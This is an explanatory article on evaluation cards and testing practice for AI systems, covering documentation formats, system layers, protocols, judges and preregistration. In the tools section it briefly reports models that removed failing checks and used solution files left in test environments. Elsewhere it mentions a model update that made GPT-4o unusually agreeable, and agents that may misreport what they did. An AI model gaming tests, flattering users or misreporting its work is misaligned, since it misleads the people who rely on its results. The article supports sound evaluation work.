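# Evaluation cards for AI testing, and what laboratory scores say about real-world performance

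## What an evaluation card is

An evaluation card is a structured record of one test of an AI system. It identifies the system and describes the data, how the testers ran and scored the test, and the result. Companies, universities and government institutes run large numbers of such tests, many of them on language models (the models behind chatbots and coding assistants), and the results often reach the public as single figures in a product announcement or a ranking. A card keeps the figure together with the facts a reader needs to interpret it.

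Suppose a supplier advertises an assistant that scored "91% on a benchmark" (a standard test for comparing systems). A buyer who has only that phrase does not know which version of the model was tested, or whether it answered from memory or could search a set of documents. The 91% may come from one attempt per question or from the best of ten. If some of the questions were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the score partly reflects memorization. The buyer also does not know who or what judged the answers, which could have been a human expert, a short script or another language model. The buyer cannot tell whether the wrong answers were harmless slips or were concentrated on the kind of question that matters most, or whether the supplier ran the test itself. Even with all these details, the buyer would not know whether a system that does well on this benchmark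 also does well with the buyer's own customers.

### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is the whole process of testing an AI system, from designing and running the test to analysing the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run such tests since the late 1960s, starting with fingerprint-identification systems. The glossary in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft for a workshop, defines an evaluation as a self-contained set of experiments including documentation, data, metrics, system descriptions, results and analysis, so a score alone is only part of an evaluation.

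*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) defines a *benchmark* as a dataset combined with metrics and the processing steps before and after the model's answer. Each question or task in it is an *item*. Usage varies. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the larger exercise, and notes that others often call the first a benchmark and the second an evaluation. The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union, so its terms are likely to appear in official documents.

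The *construct* is the ability or property that the testers want to measure. One of the Network's examples, a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, is fairly concrete. Another is mathematical reasoning, which testers can't observe directly and have to infer from answers to particular items.

The *protocol* is the full set of procedures for running and scoring a test. It covers which items testers choose, how they format the prompts (the text the model receives), how they query the model and how they score its output. Two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores because they followed different protocols.

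The *system under test* is everything whose behaviour produced the score, including the model and its settings, the operator's instructions, any tools and filters, and the surrounding software. Developers call that software a scaffold when it lets a model use tools and work in several steps. Some official documents define "model" much more narrowly. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft that may become an international standard, restricts the word to the model's architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training sets. It leaves whole systems to future work because documentation practice for them is less mature, and it reports finding no principled way to include some components, such as a filter on the model's output, while excluding others. The choice is defensible, but a supplier could follow the draft completely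 and never mention a filter that blocks some of its customers' questions.

Two further terms describe what a score is evidence of. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its authors say it measures. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. For example, if a test of skill in applying the rules on state benefits copies its questions from a public leaflet, a model can do well by reciting the leaflet, and construct validity is poor. Better questions might require the model to apply the rules but still be tidily worded and include every relevant fact, whereas people who write to a benefits office leave facts out. A high score on the better questions would be good evidence of the skill, but weaker evidence of how the model would handle the letters the office receives.

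### From datasheets to records of the test itself

Evaluation cards developed from earlier documents that describe datasets and models. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which are structured questionnaires about where a dataset came from, what it contains and what uses suit it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a trained model, its intended uses and its performance for different demographic groups. System cards are broader and cover a complete system, including its training data, architecture and the setting in which people use it.

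Model cards and system cards usually contain test scores. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta's research laboratory, objects that model cards have no structured place for the methods and assumptions behind those scores. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) also argues for a separate record, because model cards date from a time when organisations mostly built their own models for particular purposes and readers needed to know about training and intended use. Many users now take a general-purpose model off the shelf, and they mainly need to know what it can and cannot do.

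An evaluation card describes a single test of a particular system, including the protocol, the data and the result. A model card describes a model, and a system card describes a product built around one or more models. A benchmark card describes the test itself, so it stays the same whichever model is tested. When a supplier updates its model, the benchmark card still applies, but the existing evaluation card describes the older version.

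### Four formats

Researchers have proposed several standard formats since 2024. BenchmarkCards, the earliest of the four compared below, cover a benchmark's purpose, data, methods and limitations. A BenchmarkCard may list baseline results for reference, but it is not meant to document any one model's performance.

EvalCards, short for Evaluation Disclosure Cards, are brief summaries of the tests that a developer ran on one model. They list each result with the ability tested, the benchmark, the metric and the prompting method. Dhar and colleagues also want a "zero-shot" score for each benchmark, from prompts with no worked examples, so that readers can compare models under the same conditions. In their sample card for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, only three of the nine capability results are zero-shot. The other six come from prompts with between three and fifteen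 worked examples. The model scored 85.1 on a test of school arithmetic with eight examples, and 32.5 on a test of harder mathematics with four. For safety, the developer had published a single average of 80.6 over six datasets, from which Dhar and colleagues could not work out how the model did on toxicity or bias. Although they had chosen a developer known for openness, they had to search cited papers and benchmark websites to find out which metric a score used.

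The developer fills in an EvalCard at release and keeps it where users find the model. Dhar and colleagues give the developer this job because it knows the model best and has usually run most of the tests already. Relying on the developer is also the format's weak point, because the card covers whatever tests the developer chose to run. The same paper warns that developers can report selectively and satisfy a regulator with an incomplete disclosure. It argues that readers still benefit from seeing what nobody has evaluated. That is true of readers who know which tests to expect, but an official buying software may not know.

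Eval Factsheets describe a method of evaluation and leave aside the scores of particular systems. Bordes and colleagues arrange 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, under five dimensions:

- Context: who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose.
- Scope: which abilities and properties it measures, and with what kinds of input and output.
- Structure: where the data came from, how much there is and how its authors divided it.
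- Method: the procedure, including who or what judges the answers and how much access to the model the testers need.
- Alignment: the evidence that results are reliable and valid, along with known weaknesses. (The word has nothing to do here with aligning AI to human intentions.)

Bordes and colleagues tried the questionnaire on three well-known benchmarks that are scored in very different ways. ImageNet compares a model's label for a photograph with a human annotator's, and the completed sheet includes an estimate that 5% of the human labels are wrong. HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems and runs the model's code against automatic checks. Its sheet lists several limitations, including that the checks are public, which makes contamination possible, and that they do not cover security or documentation. In MT-Bench, chatbots answer 80 two-turn questions and another model, GPT-4,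 picks the better of two answers. The sheet records that GPT-4's choices agreed with human preferences 80% of the time. A buyer with a HumanEval score could learn a good deal from such a sheet about what the score can mean, but not about how the supplier's own system obtained it.

The newest format, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), is also a working website. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a research community of more than 500 people, and combines existing information about benchmarks, models and individual test results. The coalition treats every published result as a claim and every empty field as "a claim not made", and it does not estimate missing scores. It links each score to its source document and visibly separates the model developer's own (first-party) results from independent (third-party) ones. The site shows empty fields beside completed ones. This partly addresses selective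 reporting, because readers can see what is missing without knowing in advance what to look for.

| Format | What one record documents | Fields | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards (2024), by Sokol and colleagues | One benchmark | Basic details; purpose and users; data; methodology; targeted risks; ethical and legal considerations | The benchmark's authors, who can start from an automatic draft |
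| EvalCards (November 2025), by Dhar and colleagues | One model, with the tests its developer reports | Input and output types; languages; capability results; safety results; footnotes | The model's developer, at release |
| Eval Factsheets (December 2025), by Bordes and colleagues | One evaluation method | 27 questions on context, scope, structure, method and alignment | Mainly the people who created the evaluation |
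| Evaluation Cards (June 2026), by the EvalEval Coalition | Reported results, together with their model and benchmark | Benchmark, model and test-run details; source of each score; missing fields | Software, from what developers, benchmark authors and independent testers publish or submit |

The proposals are meant to be used together. Bordes and colleagues expect many model cards to point to a single factsheet, and Dhar and colleagues suggest linking each EvalCard to the BenchmarkCards for its tests.

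The names are much less consistent. Bordes and colleagues put the heading "Evaluation card" on their three sample factsheets, which describe benchmarks. *SPHERE* (2025) introduces another kind of "evaluation card", which researchers can use to plan or document studies of people working with language models through an interface, and applies it to 39 published papers. If a public body's contract said "the supplier shall provide an evaluation card", the supplier could provide a description of a benchmark with no score for its own product and reasonably argue that it had complied. Listing the required contents in the contract would work better.

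### A benefits office starts a card

In an invented example, a benefits office wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions. Its staff test one product on 400 questions, 300 of which they class as routine and 100 as complex. The assistant answers 288 of the routine questions and 76 of the complex ones correctly, for a total of 364, or 91%. Of the 36 wrong answers, 24 are to complex questions, which make up only a quarter of the test.

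The office starts with an almost empty card that has four parts. The technology part describes the system under test, and the protocol part describes how staff ran and scored the test. The data part covers the questions and what they are supposed to measure, and the results part records the outcome.

| Part | On the card so far | Still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "AI assistant for claimants' questions" | Model and version; settings; instructions; tools and filters; surrounding software |
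| Protocol | Nothing | How staff entered the questions; attempts per question; who marked the answers, and by what rule |
| Data | 400 questions, 300 routine and 100 complex | Source of the questions; the construct; what made a question "complex"; any sign of contamination |
| Results | 364 of 400 correct (91%): 288 of 300 routine, 76 of 100 complex | Uncertainty of the figures; kinds of error and how serious they were |

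The office knows more than the buyer who has only the supplier's advertisement, because it knows the size of the test and the results for both groups of questions. But it could not repeat the test from this card. If the supplier released a new version and the score rose to 94%, staff could not tell whether the product had improved or a different colleague had marked the answers more generously.

The office also does not yet have a *deployment requirement*, a written statement of how well an assistant must perform, for which claimants and under what conditions, before it goes into use. Without one, the office has nothing to compare the 91% with.

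## Recording what was tested

The benefits office's card describes the technology as "AI assistant for claimants' questions". Naming the model inside the assistant would help, but would not fully identify the system tested. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chat products with the closest matching models on the developers' APIs, the connections through which other software sends requests to a model. On identical questions from nine benchmarks, the chat products scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat product (90.8% to 93.9%).

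Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each product ran the same version of the model as the API, because the companies generally do not say. A buyer who knows only the model's name cannot confirm this either.

### The layers behind a score

Canada's innovation department (ISED) gives a useful standard for how much to record. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks for enough detail that others can either repeat the test or see how it relates to their own use.

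The innermost layer is the model's weights, or parameters. A developer can change them without changing the model's name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Testers should record the full dated identifier, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and the exact revision of any model whose weights they downloaded.

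Testers should record the actual values of a model's settings rather than writing "default", because defaults can change. Two such settings are reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding assistant, from high to medium to reduce delays. Its internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users complained and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Wang and colleagues varied both kinds of setting on two benchmarks of short questions and found almost no effect on accuracy, so effort may matter more in long tasks.

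The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator puts before each user's question. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code less wordy, which LeadDev describes as a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic removed it four days later, after finding that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A personal blog, ice-ice-bear (2026), reports a 3% drop in evaluation scores. But prompts do not explain every difference, because when Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to their API requests, the accuracy gap with the chat products barely changed. Ideally, a card gives the full text of the prompt, or its version number if the supplier keeps the text secret.

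With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and passes relevant extracts to the model. Other tools let the model search the web or look up a customer's account, for example. An unchanged model can start giving wrong answers because someone has left an old leaflet in the collection. Testers should list the documents and their date, the tools and what each may do, and any memory of earlier conversations. They can't always control these things. Wang and colleagues couldn't switch off web search in Gemini and had to instruct the model not to use it.

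Results seem to conflict on how much the scaffold affects scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. It had more effect on how much text the models used. One model used twice as much per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

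*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that the scaffold's effect on model rankings depends on the benchmark. It compared rankings of the same models under different scaffolds, and agreement ranged from 0.151 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low figure is very uncertain (the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577), but testers can't assume that the scaffold is unimportant. They should record the scaffold's name, version and limits, such as the maximum number of steps.

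Filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. If a filter blocks a legitimate question, the user gets no answer when the model would probably have given a right one. A filter that removes personal details may also remove a fact the model needed. Outsiders can rarely measure these effects because providers don't offer separate access to the filters. Testers should at least record which filters were on and how many test questions they blocked.

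The serving route is the provider, machines and software that run the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed the inference engine, the program that runs the model, while keeping the weights, settings and hardware the same. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on school arithmetic with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular alternative. A larger model's scores on the same test differed by less than 0.1 points across all the engines. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that providers also differ in how much text they accept for models with published weights.

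A card should therefore record the provider, the engine, the numerical precision (how finely the provider stores the weights), and any limits on input and output. Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results, has a field for whether testers used a hosted service or a local engine, but IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* notes that testers may leave fields blank.

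The last entry is the date, with start and end times, because any layer can change during a test. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code reached different users on different schedules, and for six weeks complaints about its quality were hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights were unaffected throughout, so a card with only the model's name and version would have shown no change.

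### Checking the route before scoring

Most benchmarks give a model no credit for a task it does not complete, whatever the reason. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) proposes a protocol that distinguishes tasks the model failed from tasks refused by the route used to access it. The name, also written IBIB, stands for Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark. "Iterate" refers to the authors' employer, Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses.

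The protocol defines the system under test by eight components: the model, serving route, precision, reasoning effort, limits on inputs and outputs, tools, required answer format and test software. It treats two systems as different even if only their serving routes differ, and testers may not combine their results. Stenstrom and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot get a score for "the model alone" when a model's weights are secret, because nobody outside the company controls the serving route.

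Before any scored task, testers run ten checks on the route using made-up requests. The protocol describes this step as binding. Seven of the checks test what the route can do. For example, it must accept 13 images in one request, let the model choose among 25 tools, and return an answer longer than 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other three cover disclosure and data handling, such as whether the provider reports usage and cost.

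If a route fails a check, the testers withhold the tasks and report the incompatibility instead of a zero. Once a route has passed, its failures count in the score, because a customer would encounter them too. The testers record the cause of each failure, such as a lost connection, a refusal or an answer in the wrong format. The software that decides on retries has no access to the correct answers or the scores, which prevents selective retries of wrong answers. A successful retry never replaces the first result in the main score.

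Stenstrom and colleagues tested eleven deployed systems on 128 office tasks, and scores ranged from 41.10 to 88.34. They concluded that the evidence did not support ranking the top nine. GPT-5.6 Luna came fifth with 78.65, but would have come first with 90.10 if the testers had excluded its invalid responses.

Three providers served the same weights, those of Qwen3.6-27B, at the same precision:

| Route | Score | Result of the checks |
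|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 26.12 | Failed: accepted at most 4 images, not 13 |
| CoreWeave | 62.25 | Failed: stopped at 32,768 tokens, despite advertising 262,144 |
| Unnamed provider | 68.27 | Passed all ten |

This is good evidence that reporting only a model's name can leave out a limit of the route. It is weaker evidence that the protocol detects such limits in time, because Stenstrom and colleagues completed the set of checks after the first two runs and diagnosed those failures afterwards. They ran each route only once, so the limits may not explain the whole difference in scores. The limits also matter only for certain work; an office that sends one short question at a time would never encounter either.

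One system passed all ten checks and then gave 24 answers in the wrong format. In 23 of them, the required data was surrounded by ordinary prose, which more tolerant software could have handled. Outsiders can't check the scores because the tasks are private, but the procedure is public and others could apply it to a different benchmark. Stenstrom and colleagues also say they found no documented case of a published benchmark in which a route's limit was wrongly attributed to the model.

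### Testing systems as opposed to models

IB² uses the testers' own tools and artificial documents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) addresses the finished product, while NIST's documentation draft covers only the model. The Singapore guidance focuses on the product because the same weakness does different damage in different products. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and a more independent agent might pay the wrong refund.

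The Institute therefore asks testers to start with the failures that matter for the particular use, and to treat standard benchmarks as at most a first step. Testers should access the system as its users do, with the same tools, memory and filters switched on. They should accurately reproduce the responses of connected services, but isolate the test so it cannot affect live records. Test questions should resemble real requests. When testing an agent, they should check its steps as well as the outcome, including whether it did what it reported doing.

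When a system fails, testers can examine its logs and test its components separately. If an assistant leaks personal data, for instance, they need to know whether the leak began in a tool or in the final answer before they can choose a fix.

The Institute gives an API as an example of realistic access. That is right for customers who use the API, but the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that API testing is a poor substitute for testing a chat product through its own interface. As the Institute acknowledges, the results of system tests are hard to compare across deployments because they depend so much on context.

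### Products that use several models

Some products send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model, so the product's score depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the better model answers 95% of its questions correctly and the cheaper one 80%. A test that sends four-fifths of its questions to the better model gives a score of 92%. If only two-fifths of real questions go to the better model, and each model's accuracy stays the same, the product answers 86% of them correctly.

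IB² allows such "composed" systems if the testers declare the routing rule in advance and each component passes the checks. One of its eleven systems sent visual tasks to GLM-5V-Turbo and everything else to GLM-5.2. Declaring the rule works when the rule is fixed, but commercial services may choose a model for each request, or try different versions on different customers, without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues kept the network and subscription level constant but could not rule this out.

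Shared formats do not yet fully cover systems that route questions among several models. In EvalEval's *Review summary* of comments on the Every Eval Ever format, a reviewer asks how to submit results for systems with routers, and the reply defers support for several models to a later version. For now, testers can add a note giving the routing rule and the share of questions each model answered. They should also say whether the service could switch to a backup model or provider. If the supplier will not disclose these details, the card should say so.

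### When an old card stops applying

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a system *bound* if, in all the circumstances in which people rely on the claim, the recorded identifier still leads to the configuration that the testers examined. Those circumstances may include different dates, regions and types of account. An *unbound* claim may be true of the system tested, but later readers cannot reliably reach that system to check.

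To test OpenAI's identifiers, researchers sent identical requests under six model names between March and May 2026. Each response included a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced it. Even the most stable dated version returned 37 different codes in 11,600 responses. If cards expired whenever a new code appeared, they would expire almost immediately. That rule seems too strict, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, and some changes may have no noticeable effect on answers.

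In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the output instead. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 services and compared the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where users might expect the most stability. Two providers replied to their questions but would not share details. The 19 OpenAI services showed no changes, although the threshold for detecting one was high and the study covered an earlier period than the fingerprint test. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service, but most services do not return the probabilities it needs. It also does not show whether answers have become better or worse.

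When a supplier announces a change to any recorded layer, testers should start a new card. IB² requires a new run for any difference in the test plan, however small. A small organisation could first repeat a fixed set of questions, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends preparing before release, and rerun the full test if the results change. Unchanged results are reassuring but not conclusive, since Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems Claude Code's users had reported.

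Every card should have an expiry date because the service tested can change without announcement. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per service per year, so keeping a card valid for some months is easier to defend than keeping it valid for several years.

### The technology part of the office's card

The benefits office could fill in the technology part of its card in either of these ways:

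| Layer | Badly | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | "A leading AI model" | Model M, version dated 20 August 2026 |
| Settings | "Standard" | Reasoning effort medium; temperature 0.2 |
| System prompt | Blank | Supplier's version 14; copy attached |
| Retrieval and tools | "Connected to our guidance" | Search of 212 guidance pages, copied 30 October 2026; no web search, claimant records or memory |
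| Scaffold | Blank | Supplier's assistant software 3.4; at most two searches per question |
| Filters | "Safe and secure" | Input filter removes bank details; output filter blocks legal advice; both on; 3 questions blocked |
| Serving route | "Cloud" | Supplier's hosted service, through the web page claimants will use; one model, no backup; supplier declined to name engine or precision |
| Date | "Autumn 2026" | 2–4 November 2026, 09:00–17:00 |
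| Expiry | Blank | Any announced change to the above, or 4 May 2027 if sooner |

The entries in the middle column could all be true, and would stay true even if the supplier replaced the model the next day. With the entries on the right, staff can tell that a new system prompt in January requires a new test, and can look up the three blocked questions to check whether the system should have answered them. The supplier refused to name the engine or precision, and staff can't identify them by testing, but they can ask for a contract term that requires notice before either one changes.

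## Recording the test protocol

The protocol part of a card records how testers questioned the system and scored its answers. IBM Research reports that nominally identical evaluations can give scores as much as 20 percentage points apart. Researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, noticed conflicting scores for the same model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. After a lengthy investigation, they traced the conflict to different harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model and grade its answers. A card naming the harness and its version would have made the investigation unnecessary.

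### Two official guides

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026, and no final version had appeared by early December. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the practices into three groups: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft treats automated benchmarks as best suited to structured, verifiable and stable tasks. They work less well where quality is subjective or people take part in the process.

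The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its *Best Practice* document in July 2026. It builds on NIST's draft and is written for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. It does not cover agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions. The network's members plan to give agents particular attention in further guidance, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

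The benefits office marks its answers by hand, so parts of both guides do not apply to it, but it faces most of the same decisions.

### Objective and items

Testers should settle the purpose of a test before they choose any questions. The Network gives the example of a hiring tool. An employer who fears missing strong candidates needs a tool that finds nearly all of them, while an employer with few interviewers needs one that lets few weak candidates through. The two employers would judge the same product by different metrics. The *objective* field on a card should name the construct and the decision that the result will inform. It should also state whether testers want to know the system's typical, best or worst performance.

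When choosing items, testers should read some of them and check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish the systems being compared. The *items* field gives the benchmark's version, the number of items and the rule for selecting them. It should also list any dropped items, with the reason and the date, because dropping an item after seeing the answers can change the score.

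### Prompts and the three design principles

The *prompt* field holds the exact text that surrounds each item, including instructions, worked examples and the required answer format. Wording still matters for advanced systems. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton researchers, 2026) reports more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models. Agents often coped with technical faults such as timeouts, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

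The Network draws on NIST's draft for three principles of protocol design:

- Comparability: results should support meaningful comparisons between models, versions or dates.
- External validity: test conditions should resemble actual use as far as is practical.
- Cost control: testers should weigh thoroughness against computing costs and staff time.

These principles can conflict. Giving two models the same prompt makes the comparison simple, but the prompt may suit one model better, and the other might have scored higher with better instructions. If testers tune a prompt for each model, they learn more about what each can do, but part of any difference in scores may come from the effort that went into each prompt.

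The Network recommends that testers comparing models always score them by the same criteria, but whether the prompts and settings must also match depends on the objective. A buyer comparing finished products can leave each supplier's prompt in place, since it is part of what the buyer would pay for.

External validity can also conflict with the other two principles. A realistic test of a customer-service product would use customers' own wording and allow follow-up questions. These conversations take longer to run and mark, and few other testers will have results for the same conversations.

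NIST's draft has a fourth principle, performance optimization, and the Princeton researchers want reliability added as a fifth. The Network treats optimization as a separate step, which it calls elicitation.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and effort to bring out what a model can do. Testers underestimate the model if they do too little of this. They can also overestimate it by adjusting the prompt on the same questions they use for the final score, which the Network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

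Chance alone can produce a sizeable gain. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 90% with every one of them. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will typically be about 95%. Scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, so the gain in practice would usually be smaller.

The Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets. Testers explore with two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the items and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These shares are only a rule of thumb, and they leave small tests with few scored items. In a test of 400 questions, only 80 to 120 would count towards the result. A small organisation that wants to know how a product performs as delivered may do better not to tune at all.

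The *elicitation* field should list every version of the protocol that testers tried, including those they discarded, along with what they changed, why, and how the results differed. A reader can then see whether testers made three attempts at a good prompt for one model and 300 for its competitor.

### Limits, attempts and tools

The *limits* field gives the maximum tokens, time, cost and steps per item, and how many items reached a limit. These limits can determine a result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which agents' scores kept rising as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude. In other tests, small gains in efficiency made a large difference to accuracy because time limits cut runs short.

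The *attempts* field needs both the number of attempts per question and the rule for combining their results. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt. With five attempts per question, its average score is 70%. If one success in five is enough (pass@5), it scores 99.8%. If all five must succeed (pass^5), it scores 16.8%. Pass@5 might suit a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, while pass^5 might suit a service that has to be right every time.

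The technology part of the card already lists the system's tools, so the *tools* field only needs to record any that testers switched off or restricted. Smith reports that NIST's draft treats internet access as an especially important choice because a model may find the answers online. Models have also removed failing checks and found solution files left in the test environment. The Network advises testers to disable internet access unless the task needs it. But if a product normally searches the web, a test without search measures a different system. In that case, testers could leave search on, block pages known to contain the answers, and check the logs for any other pages that contain them.

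### Scoring and checking the scorer

A short program can compare a multiple-choice answer with a key. Longer answers need a human marker or a model judge, which is another language model that grades them against a rubric (a written set of levels with criteria for each). The Network warns that a preference for automatic scoring can lead testers to measure what a machine can mark easily rather than what they wanted to measure.

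Changing the judge can change the score, so the *scoring* field should identify the judge as carefully as the system under test. It should include the judge's model, version, settings and full instructions, and whether the judge sees a reference answer. If there are several judges, it should also include how testers combine the verdicts. Testers should keep the judge's logs.

The *scorer check* field records how well the judge agrees with people. Suppose the benefits office tries a judge on 100 answers that staff have already marked:

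| | Judge marks right | Judge marks wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mark right | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| Staff mark wrong | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The judge agrees with staff on 95 answers, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 91. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Given how often the judge and staff each pass an answer, they would agree 86.1% of the time by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.95 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) = 0.64. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of zero.

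Using the judge would raise the score from 91% to 94%, but the errors matter more to the office than either figure. The judge misses four of the nine wrong answers.

Nine wrong answers are also too few to show reliably how often the judge would miss one. The Network recommends checking judges on a representative sample. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample, with similar numbers from each class, when people check a model's labels. A representative sample gives a fair estimate of overall agreement, while a balanced one gives a better estimate of how often the judge misses wrong answers. Testers who can use both should do so, and the card should name the kind of sample used. It should also report how often two people agree, because a judge cannot consistently agree with markers who disagree among themselves.

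### Refusals and crashes

A system may refuse a question, stop without explanation or crash, and testers should decide before the run how to count each of these. A refusal doesn't show whether a model can do a task, but for a customer with a legitimate request it is a failure, even if the model could have done the task. The *refusals and crashes* field should therefore give the counting rule and separate totals for refusals, unexplained stops and crashes, so that readers with a different purpose can recalculate the score.

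Repairs can bias the score, because testers who investigate only disappointing results will fix the faults that lowered it and miss those that raised it. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, cautions in its *autonomy evals guide* that testers may overestimate a model if they dismiss real failures as spurious. The Network advises starting with small runs to find faults early, and labelling each log as debugging, development or final. The card should state which items testers ran again and why.

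### Registering the plan in advance

Testers who make these decisions after seeing the results can choose whatever flatters the system. Preregistration makes this easier to detect, because testers file a dated plan before they collect any data. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, set out a procedure in six phases:

1. State the goals of the evaluation.
2. Design it, including how to analyse the data.
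3. Write a project plan and submit it to a time-stamped repository.
4. Collect the data.
5. Analyse the data.
6. Draw conclusions, then file the final report with the plan and explain every deviation.

Testers may make the plan public or share it only with a review board or another trusted party. They can still change it, as long as they document the change.

Carro and colleagues take the idea from fields such as medicine and psychology, where pressure for positive results led to selective reporting. Companies that test their own AI products have a similar incentive. Carro and colleagues also argue that a record such as an Eval Factsheet can make questionable practices look respectable after the fact. An evaluation card has the same weakness if testers fill it in only at the end, so the *plan* field should give the date of the registered plan and list any deviations from it.

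A time stamp proves less for an AI benchmark than for a clinical trial. A large trial is hard to run in secret, but a tester could run a benchmark overnight and then register the version that worked. Carro and colleagues reply that this is harder when outside reviewers can require changes to the plan. The Network's definition of preregistration also includes review, so testers must have the experiments and a draft report approved before they start setting up the model.

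The evidence for PREP-Eval is limited. Its six worked examples are five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so they show that the template fits many kinds of evaluation but not that it changes what testers report.

### METR's example protocol for agents

METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether an AI agent could carry out seriously harmful tasks without human help. It is only version 0.1, but the Network still refers readers to it for agent testing, and it is a good model of how to write a protocol. It begins with the risks that the test targets and those it would miss, such as the use of AI to make convincing deepfakes. It also gives reasons for its main choices:

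- Elicitation: testers improve the agent on development tasks and keep the test tasks separate. They ask whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the results.
- Limits: each task gets a computing budget worth at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it.
- Repetition: if a safety claim requires 95% confidence that the score is below a threshold, testers repeat the tasks until they have it, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise they treat the model as above the threshold.
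- Checks: someone reads every run that earned less than full marks and finds out why. The cause may be a fault in the task or the software.

METR also specifies how to combine the results. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the level before. Testers average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get a total, L. They then convert L to a "horizon" of 4^L / 60 hours. METR illustrates this with invented agents, two of which appear here:

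| Time a person needs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
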